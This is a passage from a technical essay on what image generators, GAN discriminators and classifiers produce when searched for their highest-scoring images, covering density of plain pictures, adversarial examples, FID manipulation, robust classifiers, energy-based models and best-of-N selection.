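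The training data contained no cartoons. This is plausible for the faces, because Karras and colleagues had paid online workers to remove statues and paintings from the dataset. Karczewski and colleagues saw similar cartoons and blur with Stable Diffusion 2.1, even after adding "A photo of" to every prompt. That model works on a compressed version of the image, so measuring density in pixels cannot fully explain the cartoons and blur.

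They then blurred 192 real face photographs at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 pictures, blurred and unblurred, the model's log-likelihood had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the picture contained, measured by its file size after PNG compression. Six-sevenths of the pictures were blurred, so file sizes varied very widely. The correlation among ordinary photographs alone may well be weaker.

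### Why plain pictures are dense

Density is probability divided by volume. Photographs of a clear sky differ in only a few ways, such as colour and brightness, so they occupy a small region of pixel space. Photographs of grass can differ in the position of every blade, so the same amount of probability is spread over far more pictures.

Suppose a picture can vary by about 1 unit in each free direction and by only 0.01 in each fixed one. Fixing a free direction squeezes the probability into a hundredth of the width, so the density rises a hundredfold. If two kinds of picture are equally common but one has ten fewer free directions, its probability density is 10²⁰ times higher. If that simpler kind is a million times rarer, its density is still 10¹⁴ times higher. Karczewski and colleagues explain their cartoons in a similar way, and call the number of ways a picture can vary locally its local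 intrinsic dimension. The explanation also fits the handwritten 1s, which Krusinga and colleagues describe as very well aligned and similar to each other.

Blurry pictures are like the run of 1,000 heads. At any one spot in a photograph, the most probable amount of fine detail may be close to none, because light and dark deviations are about equally likely. But a real photograph has thousands of these deviations. A picture without any has a higher probability density than real photographs do, yet it almost never occurs.

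Other experiments had similar results. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) ranked 12,000 generated images by likelihood and found that the most likely ones had simple content and clean backgrounds, but not necessarily better quality. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) trained networks to output log probabilities for photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. Two networks trained on separate sets of photographs gave nearly identical values, so the densities depended little on which photographs were used for training.

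Guth and colleagues also found that photographs fit the simple account of typical sets less well than coin flips do. The log density of a sample of 512 numbers from a bell curve varies by only about 16 nats either way, but that of a photograph depends heavily on its content, and some plain, real photographs have very high density. The typical set of photographs therefore spans a broad range of densities, and Karczewski and colleagues' images lie far above the part of that range that ordinary sampling reaches.

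Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from photographs themselves and how much from model error. Krusinga and colleagues argue that even the true density would be hard to interpret. They contrast this with work that attributes the difficulty to models estimating density poorly for images unlike their training data. The agreement between Guth's networks supports Krusinga's view for real photographs, but it does not settle the question for cartoons, where a model has no similar training images to correct its estimate.

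### The most probable essay

Soares's defender had described the most probable essay as a single word, or one word repeated. Both follow from the way a language model calculates a text's probability, which is to multiply the probabilities of successive words. If each word has a probability of about one in ten, a particular 500-word essay has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A one-word essay is far more probable, even if the model gives only a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping so soon. Dividing the log probability by the length removes the advantage of being short, but then the highest score goes to repetition. Once a word has appeared fifty times in a row, the next copy is almost certain, so the average probability per word approaches 1 as the repetition continues.

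An image has a fixed number of pixels, so it cannot be short, but it can be repetitive. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) reports that PixelCNN++, an image model that predicts one pixel after another as a language model predicts words, gives smooth pictures higher probability than cluttered ones. A picture of a blank wall repeats nearly the same pixel, much as a text might repeat one word. The defender's analogy was therefore a better guide to the diffusion results than the zero-latent face was.

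The analogy does not show that the densest images are monstrous. A cartoon face or a blurred one is still recognisable. A blank picture is alien by the definition used here, because nobody could tell it was meant to be a face, but it isn't weird in the way "eldritch" suggests. The practical lesson is to avoid both extremes. Karczewski and colleagues accept that guidance may help by limiting low-density outliers, but warn against pushing for the highest density. *Devil is in the Details* offers ways to choose a density for each sample instead of maximising it.

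These blank or blurry pictures also differ from optimised artefacts. When a recogniser gives a meaningless pattern a high face score, the score is wrong and better training might correct it, but the high density of a blank or blurry picture may be entirely correct. Even a perfect model of the training photographs would assign its highest densities to plain, untypical pictures, so making a generator more accurate would not make its most probable image a better portrait.

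## Searching a frozen discriminator for its favourite image

The commenter who thought Soares meant the discriminator predicted that its top-scoring image would look at least as weird as DeepDream's pictures. The commenter also predicted that a generator that kept training against a frozen discriminator would start to make nonhuman images.

Nobody seems to have published a clean test of either prediction. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) suggests that this is because attackers gain little by fooling a discriminator, which is not used after training. The survey lists only one attack on discriminators, which infers whether a particular image was in the training set. The evidence therefore comes from theory, searches of other recognisers and a few experiments that come close to a clean test.

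### Outside the training images

The formula for the ideal discriminator, D∗ = p/(p + q), gives no value for an image that neither the data nor the generator produces. Deriving it requires assuming, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs does, that the discriminator's output for each image can be set independently of its output for every other image. A real network uses the same weights for all images, so training it on faces also changes its output for television static, and nothing in training checks whether that output makes sense.

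The discriminator is trained on some garbage images early on, because an untrained generator makes nothing else. But those images disappear as the generator improves, and later changes to the discriminator's weights can undo what it learned from them.

Even an ideal discriminator would be an odd thing to maximise, because D∗ is highest where real images outnumber generated ones by the largest factor. Suppose a generator draws most faces as often as they occur in the data but draws people in hats only a tenth as often. An ordinary face then scores 0.5 and a face under a hat scores 10/11, or about 0.91, although the hat does not make the picture more face-like. If the generator were perfect, every face would score exactly 0.5 and the search could not single one out.

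Real discriminators can also do badly on ordinary photographs. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced BigGAN, reports that the discriminator overfits its training set. According to figures quoted in an online discussion, *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, the discriminators were right about more than 98 percent of the ImageNet photographs they had trained on, but only 50 to 55 percent of those they had not seen. One participant found this odd, since a discriminator that had simply memorised its photographs should reject all others. Their best guess was that the network "acts nonsensically" on anything outside its training data.

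That guess may go too far. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) tested discriminators on images that attackers had subtly altered to fool a separate classifier. The discriminators had not been trained on such images, yet they scored the altered images lower, and the most damaging attacks tended to get the lowest scores. However, unlike a search for the discriminator's favourite image, those attacks were not designed to raise its score.

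### Climbing the score

The usual search method is gradient ascent on pixels. The network's weights stay fixed and only the picture changes:

1. Start with an image x, which may be random noise or a photograph.
2. Compute s(x), the discriminator's raw output before its conversion to a probability. A higher s means a higher D.
3. Compute the gradient g of s with respect to x. It has one entry for each colour value in the picture, giving the rate at which s rises as that value increases.
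4. Move every colour value by a small amount α in the direction that raises s, and cut off anything outside the permitted range: x ← clip(x + α · sign(g)).
5. Repeat from step 2 until s stops rising.

The steps can be tiny because their effects add up across the picture. To a first approximation, one step raises s by α times the sum of the absolute values in g. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. Suppose moving one of them across its whole range would change s by 0.01 on average. Moving all of them by 1/255 of the range, which few people would notice, then raises s by about 7.7, enough to take D from 0.5 to 0.9995.

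*A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) ran essentially this procedure on Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, to show how someone could exploit a quality metric based on it. The search started from random images and raised the probability of each of the 1,000 categories in turn. Starting from a GAN's pictures made the results more realistic, so the results depend on the starting point as well as the function being maximised.

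DeepDream made this kind of search famous in 2015. It maximises the response of a chosen layer inside a classifier, rather than the score for a label, and works at several image sizes to bring out both coarse and fine patterns. In the same year, Anh Nguyen and co-authors searched for images that scored highly for a label. The optimisation produced fully alien images that classifiers labelled with great confidence but people could not recognise.

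Later sources describe similar results. *Image Generation with Classification Models I*, a page on a personal website, says that almost none of the inputs a standard classifier labels confidently look like real images. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), which proposes a way to avoid the problem, says that such optimisation usually produces noise-like patterns.

A discriminator might do better than these classifiers because one of its two categories is for faulty images. An ImageNet classifier has to assign every picture to one of its categories, none of which is for pictures that show nothing. The discriminator's extra category helps only if the faults in its training images resemble the ones a search would introduce.

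### Small changes and invisible patterns

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. An attacker can make one by taking one or more steps of gradient ascent from a photograph. Continuing for longer can produce a fooling image. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes deep networks as susceptible to these attacks.

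Liu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial symmetric GANs*, found that changing the colour values of real images by at most 1/255 each was enough to make a GAN discriminator's final score wrong. They also plotted the gradient of the score for photographs of celebrities. For a standard discriminator, the gradient looked like noise and bore no visible relation to the face. When they also trained the discriminator on altered real photographs, the outline of a face appeared in the gradient.

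This is the best evidence on the commenter's first prediction because it concerns the final score that a search would maximise. However, it covers only the area close to real images. Liu and colleagues also made their changes to produce wrong scores for real photographs, whereas Soares's search would look for pictures that score as more real than any photograph. Still, if the gradient near a real face looks like noise, there is little reason to expect that following it far would produce a face.

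A network's responses to changes that people cannot see may be meaningless quirks that better training would remove. Alternatively, the network may be using patterns that are invisible to people but do predict the right answer in its data. Training rewards accuracy, so it will favour an invisible texture over a visible ear whenever the texture predicts the label better.

A discriminator can use many patterns that people can't see, such as the regular traces that many generators leave in fine detail. If it relied on these traces, it might give its highest score to a picture with exactly the fine texture of a photograph, whether or not the picture contained a face.

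If the second account is right, failing Soares's test would mean less than he implied. A strange top-scoring image would still be an optimised artefact, since it would not contain a face, but it could reflect something true that the discriminator had learned about photographs. The two accounts also differ on whether more data would help. It might remove a quirk, but not a pattern that keeps predicting the right answer.

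### Discriminator Dreaming

*Discriminator Synthesis* (Porres, 2021) came closest to searching a face GAN's discriminator for its favourite image. Porres replaced the classifier in DeepDream with the discriminators of StyleGAN2 models, including several trained on faces and others on cars, cats, churches and Minecraft scenes. He called the method Discriminator Dreaming and intended it for making art.

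Most of the published pictures start from the same photograph of a face. For the largest models, Porres tried layers that work on grids from 256 by 256 down to 4 by 4. Layers on larger grids generally gave nothing meaningful, and the last layers, including the one that outputs the final score, "added little of interest". Without an extra resizing step, the pictures were fuzzy and sometimes completely different.

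These pictures do not settle the point Soares raised. A middle layer can respond strongly to a feature that the discriminator counts as a sign of a fake, so exciting that layer may lower the final score, and Porres does not report the final scores of his pictures. The search also started from a photograph of a face, so it did not have to find one. Porres also ran the method from random noise, but the example he shows uses a model trained on satellite images and maximises the response of intermediate layers. His remark about the last layers is an artist's judgement of how the results looked, and it could mean either that the picture hardly changed or that it filled with dull noise.

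One small experiment did start from noise and follow the gradient of a discriminator's final output. *Towards Efficient and Unbiased Implementation of Lipschitz Continuity in GANs* (2019) trained a discriminator to separate ten noise images from ten real ones, while limiting how fast its output could change from one image to another. When the paper's own method enforced that limit, the gradient at each noise image pointed towards one of the real images, whereas with a more common method it tended to point towards a blend of several. This suggests that such a search doesn't have to end in nonsense. But the discriminator had only ten real images to learn, and the search started from the same noise images it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar parts of pixel space.

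*Inferring a Third Spatial Dimension from 2D Histological Images* (2018) also searched directly against a fixed discriminator. It adjusted a three-dimensional model of a tissue sample until its flat projections fooled the discriminator. However, it then added those projections to the discriminator's training data and repeated the process, so the discriminator could correct any mistakes the search had found.

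A clean test would start from noise, maximise the final score of a trained face discriminator and publish the resulting pictures with their scores. It would not be hard to run. Liu and colleagues' gradients suggest that the most likely result for a standard discriminator is something close to static. That would be alien, but duller than the "horrifying" image some people in the 2022 thread expected. DeepDream's recognisable shapes come partly from using intermediate layers and several image sizes, and a plain search of the final score uses neither.

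### Training a generator against a frozen discriminator

The second prediction concerns changing the generator's weights instead of changing pixels directly. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) argue in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best possible generator against a fixed discriminator returns the highest-scoring image for every latent. This is because the generator's reward is an average over its outputs, which can never exceed the highest single score.

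Suppose a frozen discriminator gives one face 0.9 and every other face 0.8. If the generator is trained to maximise ln D, an even mixture of many faces averages about ln 0.8, or −0.22. Producing only the top-scoring face scores ln 0.9, or −0.11, so any variety lowers the reward.

Metz and colleagues say that in ordinary training, each update of the generator is a partial collapse towards this single image. The discriminator then lowers its score for that image and the generator moves on. They showed this with points from eight clusters arranged in a ring. A standard GAN's generator concentrated on one cluster at a time and went round the ring without settling. When they made each generator update account for the discriminator's next ten updates, the generator's points spread over all eight clusters. In a harder test with handwritten digits, the standard method cycled through blobs that looked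 like unfinished digits.

Freezing the discriminator removes the correction but leaves the generator's tendency to collapse. The commenter expected weird images, but on this argument the generator would end up producing a single image for every latent. We can't tell from this argument what that image would look like, because that depends on what the discriminator scores highest. The second prediction therefore partly depends on the first. A real generator also starts from realistic faces and cannot produce every possible picture, so it might get stuck on something fairly normal.

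Some evidence suggests that generators exploit discriminators even in ordinary training. In *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2020) looked for pairs of nearly identical generated pictures where the discriminator judged one fake and the other real. Such pairs were common in several kinds of GAN, though their frequency varied a lot during training. Liu and colleagues point out that the generator learns from the same gradient that an attacker would use to make adversarial examples. They think GANs still produce meaningful pictures partly because the discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest pictures.

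Making the discriminator harder to fool also improves the generator. *Don't Let Your Discriminator Be Fooled* (Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2019) penalised discriminators whose output changed sharply when a generated image was slightly altered. On celebrity faces, this lowered a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 34.6 to 12.0. Adding random noise to the discriminator's inputs lowered it nearly as much, to 14.2, so the gain may not come entirely from resistance to deliberate attacks.

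The best-known experiment with a frozen discriminator is *Amplifying The Uncanny* (Broad, Fol Leymarie and Grierson, 2020), which took a StyleGAN trained on faces, froze its discriminator and trained the generator to make images that the discriminator would classify as fake rather than real. After 500 updates, the faces had a strong red hue, blue around the eyes, misaligned eyes and unnaturally regular hair. After 2,000, practically every latent produced the same picture, a crude caricature with barely visible human features.

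The collapse to one picture fits Metz and colleagues' argument, which applies equally to a search for the lowest score. Broad and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which each update made the next one more extreme. The strangeness of the picture is not evidence of a fault in the discriminator. A discriminator that classified every image correctly would also label a barely human caricature fake, and training towards its lowest score would also lead away from faces. The result therefore doesn't test the prediction, which was about images that a discriminator wrongly classifies as real.

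Broad and colleagues' results suggest that the image a discriminator rates most real probably changes during training, because the flaws it relies on change as its generator improves. When they repeated the process with a model saved earlier in training, the faces became muddy and washed out. With a model saved later, noses and mouths became rectangular.

The same paper mentions an earlier project in which Broad and Grierson used a frozen discriminator in its normal direction, rewarding the generator for images that the discriminator rated as real. The generator began producing a new range of images "with unexpected characteristics". This is closer to the predicted experiment, but a second network's features also guided the training, so the discriminator may not have caused the change.

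A possible counterexample comes from an image-generation competition. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes entries that deliberately reproduced the training set. In one type of entry, the discriminator first learned to recognise training images. The entrants then froze it and trained only the generator, using a fixed set of codes instead of random latents. If this works as intended, a generator can train against a frozen discriminator and produce real-looking pictures. However, the entrants had built that discriminator to identify particular images, so this case does not show what would happen with the discriminator from an ordinary face GAN.

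### Frozen features and a misleading metric

Some GANs freeze only part of the discriminator. They pass each image through a network already trained on another task, usually ImageNet classification, and train a small discriminator on that network's features. The small discriminator keeps learning, so it can still correct some mistakes, but it cannot use information the frozen features leave out.

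The metric that developers use to judge such GANs is also based on fixed features. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, passes tens of thousands of real and generated images through Inception and records 2,048 features for each. It summarises the features of each set by their average μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary together. With r for real and g for generated images,

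FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means that the two sets have more similar statistics.

*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) found that faces have little influence on FID. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so the features respond to things such as seat belts and bow ties. In generated portraits, the areas that most influenced FID were usually outside the face.

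Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID without changing the generator. From 250,000 StyleGAN2 faces, they selected 50,000 whose features best matched those of the real photographs. FID fell by 66 percent, from 5.30 to 1.78, and the same method lowered it by 72 percent on photographs of places. The selected faces looked no better, though a real improvement of that size should be obvious. Visible flaws were about as common in the images the method favoured as in those it avoided. When the researchers measured the distance with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the score for the faces improved by only 4 percent.

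The same thing can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses features from an ImageNet classifier, and compared it with StyleGAN2 at about the same FID. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and an earlier study had found that people preferred StyleGAN2's. StyleGAN2 also scored better when the distance was measured with CLIP. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think information about ImageNet categories leaked from the discriminator into the generator, which then reproduced details that improve FID but that people do not care about. The two GANs also had different generators, so the frozen features may not account for all the distortions.

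This is a mild form of the problem Soares raised. Training against fixed features improved the score more than it improved the pictures. The resulting faces were worse, but they showed no sign of unrecognisable patterns.

In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) went further and adjusted image generators already trained on ImageNet to minimise FID itself, the distance in Inception's features. One model's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. Real photographs held back from the training set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated pictures were closer to the training photographs than other real photographs were.

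The images did not look better than real photographs. When Yang and colleagues averaged the distance over six networks and scaled it so that real photographs score 1, the model improved only from 13.7 to 10.8. Models trained on newer networks' features had a worse FID but produced objects with better structure. Even the strongest generator that Yang and colleagues tested lost to real photographs when human judges compared them.

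The pictures still improved, even though the training directly optimised the output of a frozen recogniser. One likely reason is that FID compares whole sets of images and is lowest when the generated features match the real ones, so making a feature stronger than it is in photographs worsens the score. A search for the highest face score has no such limit. Yang and colleagues used the method to turn a generator that needs many steps into one that needs a single step. Training on Inception's features alone lowered FID from 292 to 0.77, but they report that the pictures could still contain artefacts.

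## When a recogniser can be searched without producing nonsense

Searching for the pictures that Inception labels most confidently usually produces noise, but when Yang and colleagues tuned generators on Inception's frozen features, the pictures stayed recognisable. The result therefore depends not only on the recogniser but also on how the search can change the picture, which patterns the recogniser has been trained to ignore, whether it keeps training during the search, and where the candidate pictures come from.

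### Building the picture at many sizes

CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, converts each picture and each caption into a list of 512 numbers. The cosine of the angle between a picture's list and a caption's list, treated as vectors, measures how well the picture fits the caption.

*Direct Ascent Synthesis* gets recognisable volcanoes, city streets and flags out of CLIP without training anything. It treats the picture I as a sum of components of different sizes:

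I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

Pᵣ is a small picture r pixels wide and r pixels high, and resize enlarges it to full size. The sizes run from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and tanh keeps the colour values within the permitted range. Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Build the picture with a wide margin around it.
2. Cut out 32 copies, shift each one at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise to each.
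3. Compute how the score of each copy would change with every component, and average the results.
4. Change all the components at once in the direction that raises the average score.

The search stops after 100 steps.

The components change how quickly different patterns grow. They do not rule out any picture, because the largest could hold pure noise by itself. The one-pixel component affects all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients at every pixel. If the score would rise equally with each pixel's brightness, this component brightens the picture 50,176 times as fast as the largest one does. If the pixel gradients alternate between plus and minus like the squares of a chessboard, they cancel in the sum and the one-pixel component does not change. Broad shapes therefore appear long before fine patterns do.

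The shifts and noise make fine patterns less effective in another way. A pattern that raises the score only at exact pixel positions stops working when the copy is shifted, so it adds little to the average score.

The paper compares three versions of the search. Ascent on plain pixels gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts, noise and two more CLIP models produced some structure but no coherent scene. Adding the components as well gave a natural-looking picture. The paper reports that the components and the random changes are both necessary, while the extra CLIP models help only marginally.

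The same CLIP weights can therefore yield noise or a volcano, depending on the search, so a noisy result is weak evidence that a recogniser has failed to learn what something looks like. This does not refute Soares, because he asked about the image with the highest score. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* stops at a picture with a good score, and some noise pattern may well score higher.

The search also tends to produce images with the caption written in them, because CLIP gives high scores to images that spell out their subject. In the paper, a negative weight on the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" suppresses this. A picture of the word "volcano" would be an artefact of optimisation, but anyone could read it. Quality also varies between runs, and some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason.

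### Training the recogniser against small changes

Developers can also change the recogniser before anyone searches it. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss after an attacker has made the worst small change to each image:

minimise E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the classification loss, y is the correct label, and δ is the attacker's change to the image. Its size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. In each training step, the attacker takes a few steps of gradient ascent on the loss, and the classifier then learns from the altered image.

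Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained an ImageNet classifier in this way with ε set to 3. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, alters each by about 2/255 of its range, which few people would notice.

To see why this affects the gradient, suppose a faint texture separates cats from dogs. Measured along the texture's direction in pixel space, cat pictures average +1 and dog pictures −1. An attacker with a budget of 3 can move a cat from +1 to −2, so a classifier that relies on the texture will call it a dog. Now suppose the shape of the ears also separates them, with averages of +10 and −10. The same attacker can only move a cat to +7. Adversarial training therefore discourages the classifier from using the texture but lets it keep using the ears. A search for a higher cat score then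 has to make changes large enough for a person to see.

Ordinary training constrains the gradient much less. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every category's score changes the gradient of each score but not the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores.

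Santurkar and colleagues generated pictures by plain gradient ascent on the category score. They started from blurry seeds drawn from a bell curve fitted to each category's training photographs. For ImageNet, the search took 60 steps and could move up to 40 units from the seed, about thirteen times the distance used in the recogniser's adversarial training. The results still looked like animals and objects, and the researchers showed random examples instead of picking the best. Training for robustness to small changes therefore also helped when the changes were much larger.

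Santurkar and colleagues' measurements show that a score can be a poor guide to picture quality. Inception Score is high when the Inception network confidently assigns each picture to one category and the pictures cover many categories. The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, but their FID was 36.0, far worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers suggest that the classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so Inception labels them with great confidence.

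Adversarial training does not ensure that the classifier learns the right visible features. Santurkar and colleagues trained one classifier to separate horses from zebras, this time limiting how much any single colour value could change. It apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky, so turning a zebra into a horse did not work as intended. Searching such a classifier for an image of a horse can produce an ordinary sky instead.

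Later results are mixed. In *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched three robust ImageNet classifiers, starting from photographs of unrelated subjects. The least accurate classifier gave the best pictures, with an FID of 15.12 (lower is better). A larger, more accurate one reached only 37.33. For the most accurate, they list an FID of 44.46 at zero search steps. That figure seems to describe the starting photographs, which suggests that searching this classifier did not improve on them.

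The approach has also worked for CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that robust versions of CLIP's image network are better than the originals at identifying similar pictures. A simple search can also show what kind of similarity they respond to. None of these experiments used a GAN's discriminator, but Liu and colleagues' earlier result suggests the approach might work there too, because the outline of a face appeared in their discriminator's gradient after similar training.

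### Training on whatever the search finds

Adversarial training covers small changes to real photographs. A more direct remedy for a bad search result is to show it to the recogniser, label it as fake and continue training. Introspective networks do this repeatedly:

1. Train a classifier to tell real images from noise.
2. Start from noise and follow the classifier's gradient towards images it rates as real.
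3. Add the results to the training data as fakes.
4. Train the classifier again and return to step 2.

The formula for the ideal discriminator shows why this can work. Since D∗ = p/(p + q), rearranging gives

p(x) = q(x) · D∗(x) / (1 − D∗(x))

Here q is the distribution of the current fakes. An ideal classifier would contain all the information needed to turn the fakes into the real distribution in one round. In practice, a classifier is reliable only near the images it has seen, so each round corrects only part of the difference and supplies new fakes for the next round.

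*Introspective Generative Modeling* (2017) developed the method for images. It took a lot of computation. *Wasserstein Introspective Neural Networks* (2017) reports that good pictures typically required a sequence of 10 to 60 networks. *A Tale of Three Probabilistic Families* (2018) notes that, unlike a GAN, the method needs no separate generator, because the classifier produces the images.

Energy-based models put the same idea in terms of probability. The network gives each image an energy E(x), and the model's density is

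q(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it for images, but training does not require it. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. If the two sets have the same distribution, these effects cancel and training stops.

Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, in *Your classifier is secretly an energy based model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier already defines such an energy. If f(x, y) is its score for category y, then

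E(x) = −ln Σ exp f(x, y)

where the sum runs over all categories. Adding the same number to every score leaves the category probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that number. Classification training leaves this number free at every image. Grathwohl and colleagues' joint energy-based model, or JEM, trains it too, so that images unlike the data receive high energy.

To sample, the model repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy and adds fresh random noise:

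x ← x − (α/2) · ∇E(x) + noise of variance α

With enough small steps, this draws images roughly in proportion to their probability. Without the noise, it would search for a very probable image, which for photographs tends to be a plain one. In practice, the runs are short. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes about 20 steps per training update, with the results of earlier runs stored for reuse. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) notes that the same steps can start from any input and tend to move it towards images to which the model assigns a higher probability.

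JEM training is unstable and often gives poor samples. Yin and colleagues report that the methods descended from it never got beyond pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. They replaced the noisy sampling with an attacker's search, building on Yin, Li and Rohde's *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*. The search starts from an unrelated photograph and takes a fixed number of steps towards lower energy, and the network then learns to tell the result from a real photograph. Its loss for this task is

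−E[ln σ(−E(x))] − E[ln(1 − σ(−E(x′)))]

where x is a real image, x′ is a search result, σ turns a number into a probability, and the E outside the brackets stands for an average. This is the GAN discriminator's loss, with σ(−E) in place of D and the search in place of a generator. The network also keeps up its adversarial training for classification.

The FIDs of all three ImageNet classifiers improved greatly, from 15.12, 37.33 and 44.46 to 5.28, 4.94 and 3.29 respectively. The best result beat two well-known diffusion models with guidance, which scored 4.59 and 3.60, though another such model reached 2.27. FID is itself computed with a frozen recogniser, but in Yin and colleagues' comparison pictures, the improved classifiers' images also have fewer visible artefacts than images from robust training alone.

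The improvement came with some loss of accuracy. The smallest classifier's accuracy fell from 64.9 to 61.3 percent when it was trained on 15-step searches, and to 56.0 percent with 30-step searches, which gave the better FID. The method also does not learn a full probability distribution. In theory, the ideal network gives every image in the data's support the same energy, so a search would stop improving its score once it reached these real-looking images. A trained network only approximates this, and it was trained on searches of a particular kind and length. A much longer search, or one from a different starting point, might still find unrealistic images that the network scores as realistic.

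Ordinary GAN training applies the same remedy. Training the generator is a search for images that the discriminator rates as real, and the generator's weights store the results. *Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes how training updates the two networks in turn, so the discriminator is trained on the generator's latest images. GANs and energy-based models are similar enough that some later versions of JEM replaced the sampling steps with a trained generator.

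*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) combines energy-based and adversarial training in another way. It starts from the observation that adversarial examples usually lie near the edge of the data's support or outside it, where energy is high. It trains the classifier to reduce the difference in energy between these examples and clean images.

### Filtering a generator's samples

Another way to avoid nonsense is to let the recogniser judge only pictures that a generator has already drawn. The discriminator rejection sampling that Azadi and colleagues used to remove stray points is the most careful version. Writing s(x) for the discriminator's raw output, as before, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For an ideal discriminator, this gives

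p(x) / q(x) = D / (1 − D) = e^s(x)

Let M be the largest value of this ratio and s_max the corresponding output. The method keeps each generated image with probability

p(x) / (M · q(x)) = e^(s(x) − s_max)

The generator draws x with density q(x), so the density of kept images is q(x) · p(x)/(M · q(x)) = p(x)/M, which is the training distribution multiplied by a constant. In theory, the method therefore corrects the generator completely, but it must draw M images on average for each one it keeps.

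The generator in the earlier example draws people in hats a tenth as often as they occur in the data. A search for the highest score would return only people in hats. Rejection sampling instead keeps every face in a hat and about a tenth of the others, which restores the right proportion.

Several assumptions behind the derivation fail in practice. No discriminator is ideal, and the generator may never produce some kinds of real image, which no filter can add. M is also unknown, so Azadi and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 samples. On ImageNet, the unadjusted formula gave 98.9 percent of samples less than a one-in-10,000 chance of being accepted. They made the method usable, though no longer exact, by raising the odds for all samples so that the top fifth of each batch had at least an even chance.

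For the best ImageNet generator, filtering raised the Inception Score from 62.4 to 76.1 and lowered FID from 14.8 to about 13.6. However, a few pictures that Inception could not classify still had a high chance of passing the filter.

Azadi and colleagues also tried keeping only the samples above a fixed score. On the grid of 25 clusters, the samples they kept missed five clusters. When they skipped the discriminator's extra training, the fixed threshold produced the cleanest points of all, but in only four clusters. Choosing the highest scores can therefore reduce variety even when every chosen sample looks good.

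### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N selection is simpler: draw N samples, score them all and return the winner. Its main protection is that it can return only something the generator would have drawn anyway. If a kind of image makes up a fraction f of the generator's output, the chance that at least one appears among N samples is

1 − (1 − f)^N

which is at most N · f. Suppose that one image in a million has a flaw that fools the scorer into giving it the top score. It will then win whenever it appears, which happens in 0.1 percent of batches of a thousand but in 63 percent of batches of a million. A flaw with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would stay out of reach of any practical batch, while a gradient search on pixels might go straight to it.

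Selection helps with flaws that the scorer recognises. In Aithal and colleagues' sample, 31 percent of generated hands had the wrong number of fingers. If a scorer always scored correct hands above incorrect ones, keeping the highest-scoring of four would lower that rate to about 1 percent, the chance that all four are wrong.

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested such searches at scale. In one experiment, they generated pictures for 200 prompts with FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. Each search used enough computation to make about 96 candidates. The scorers, which they call verifiers, included Aesthetic, which predicts how attractive people find a picture; CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture fits its prompt; and ImageReward, a broader model of human preferences. A language model separately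 graded the winning pictures out of 100.

| Verifier that chose the picture | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Language model's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

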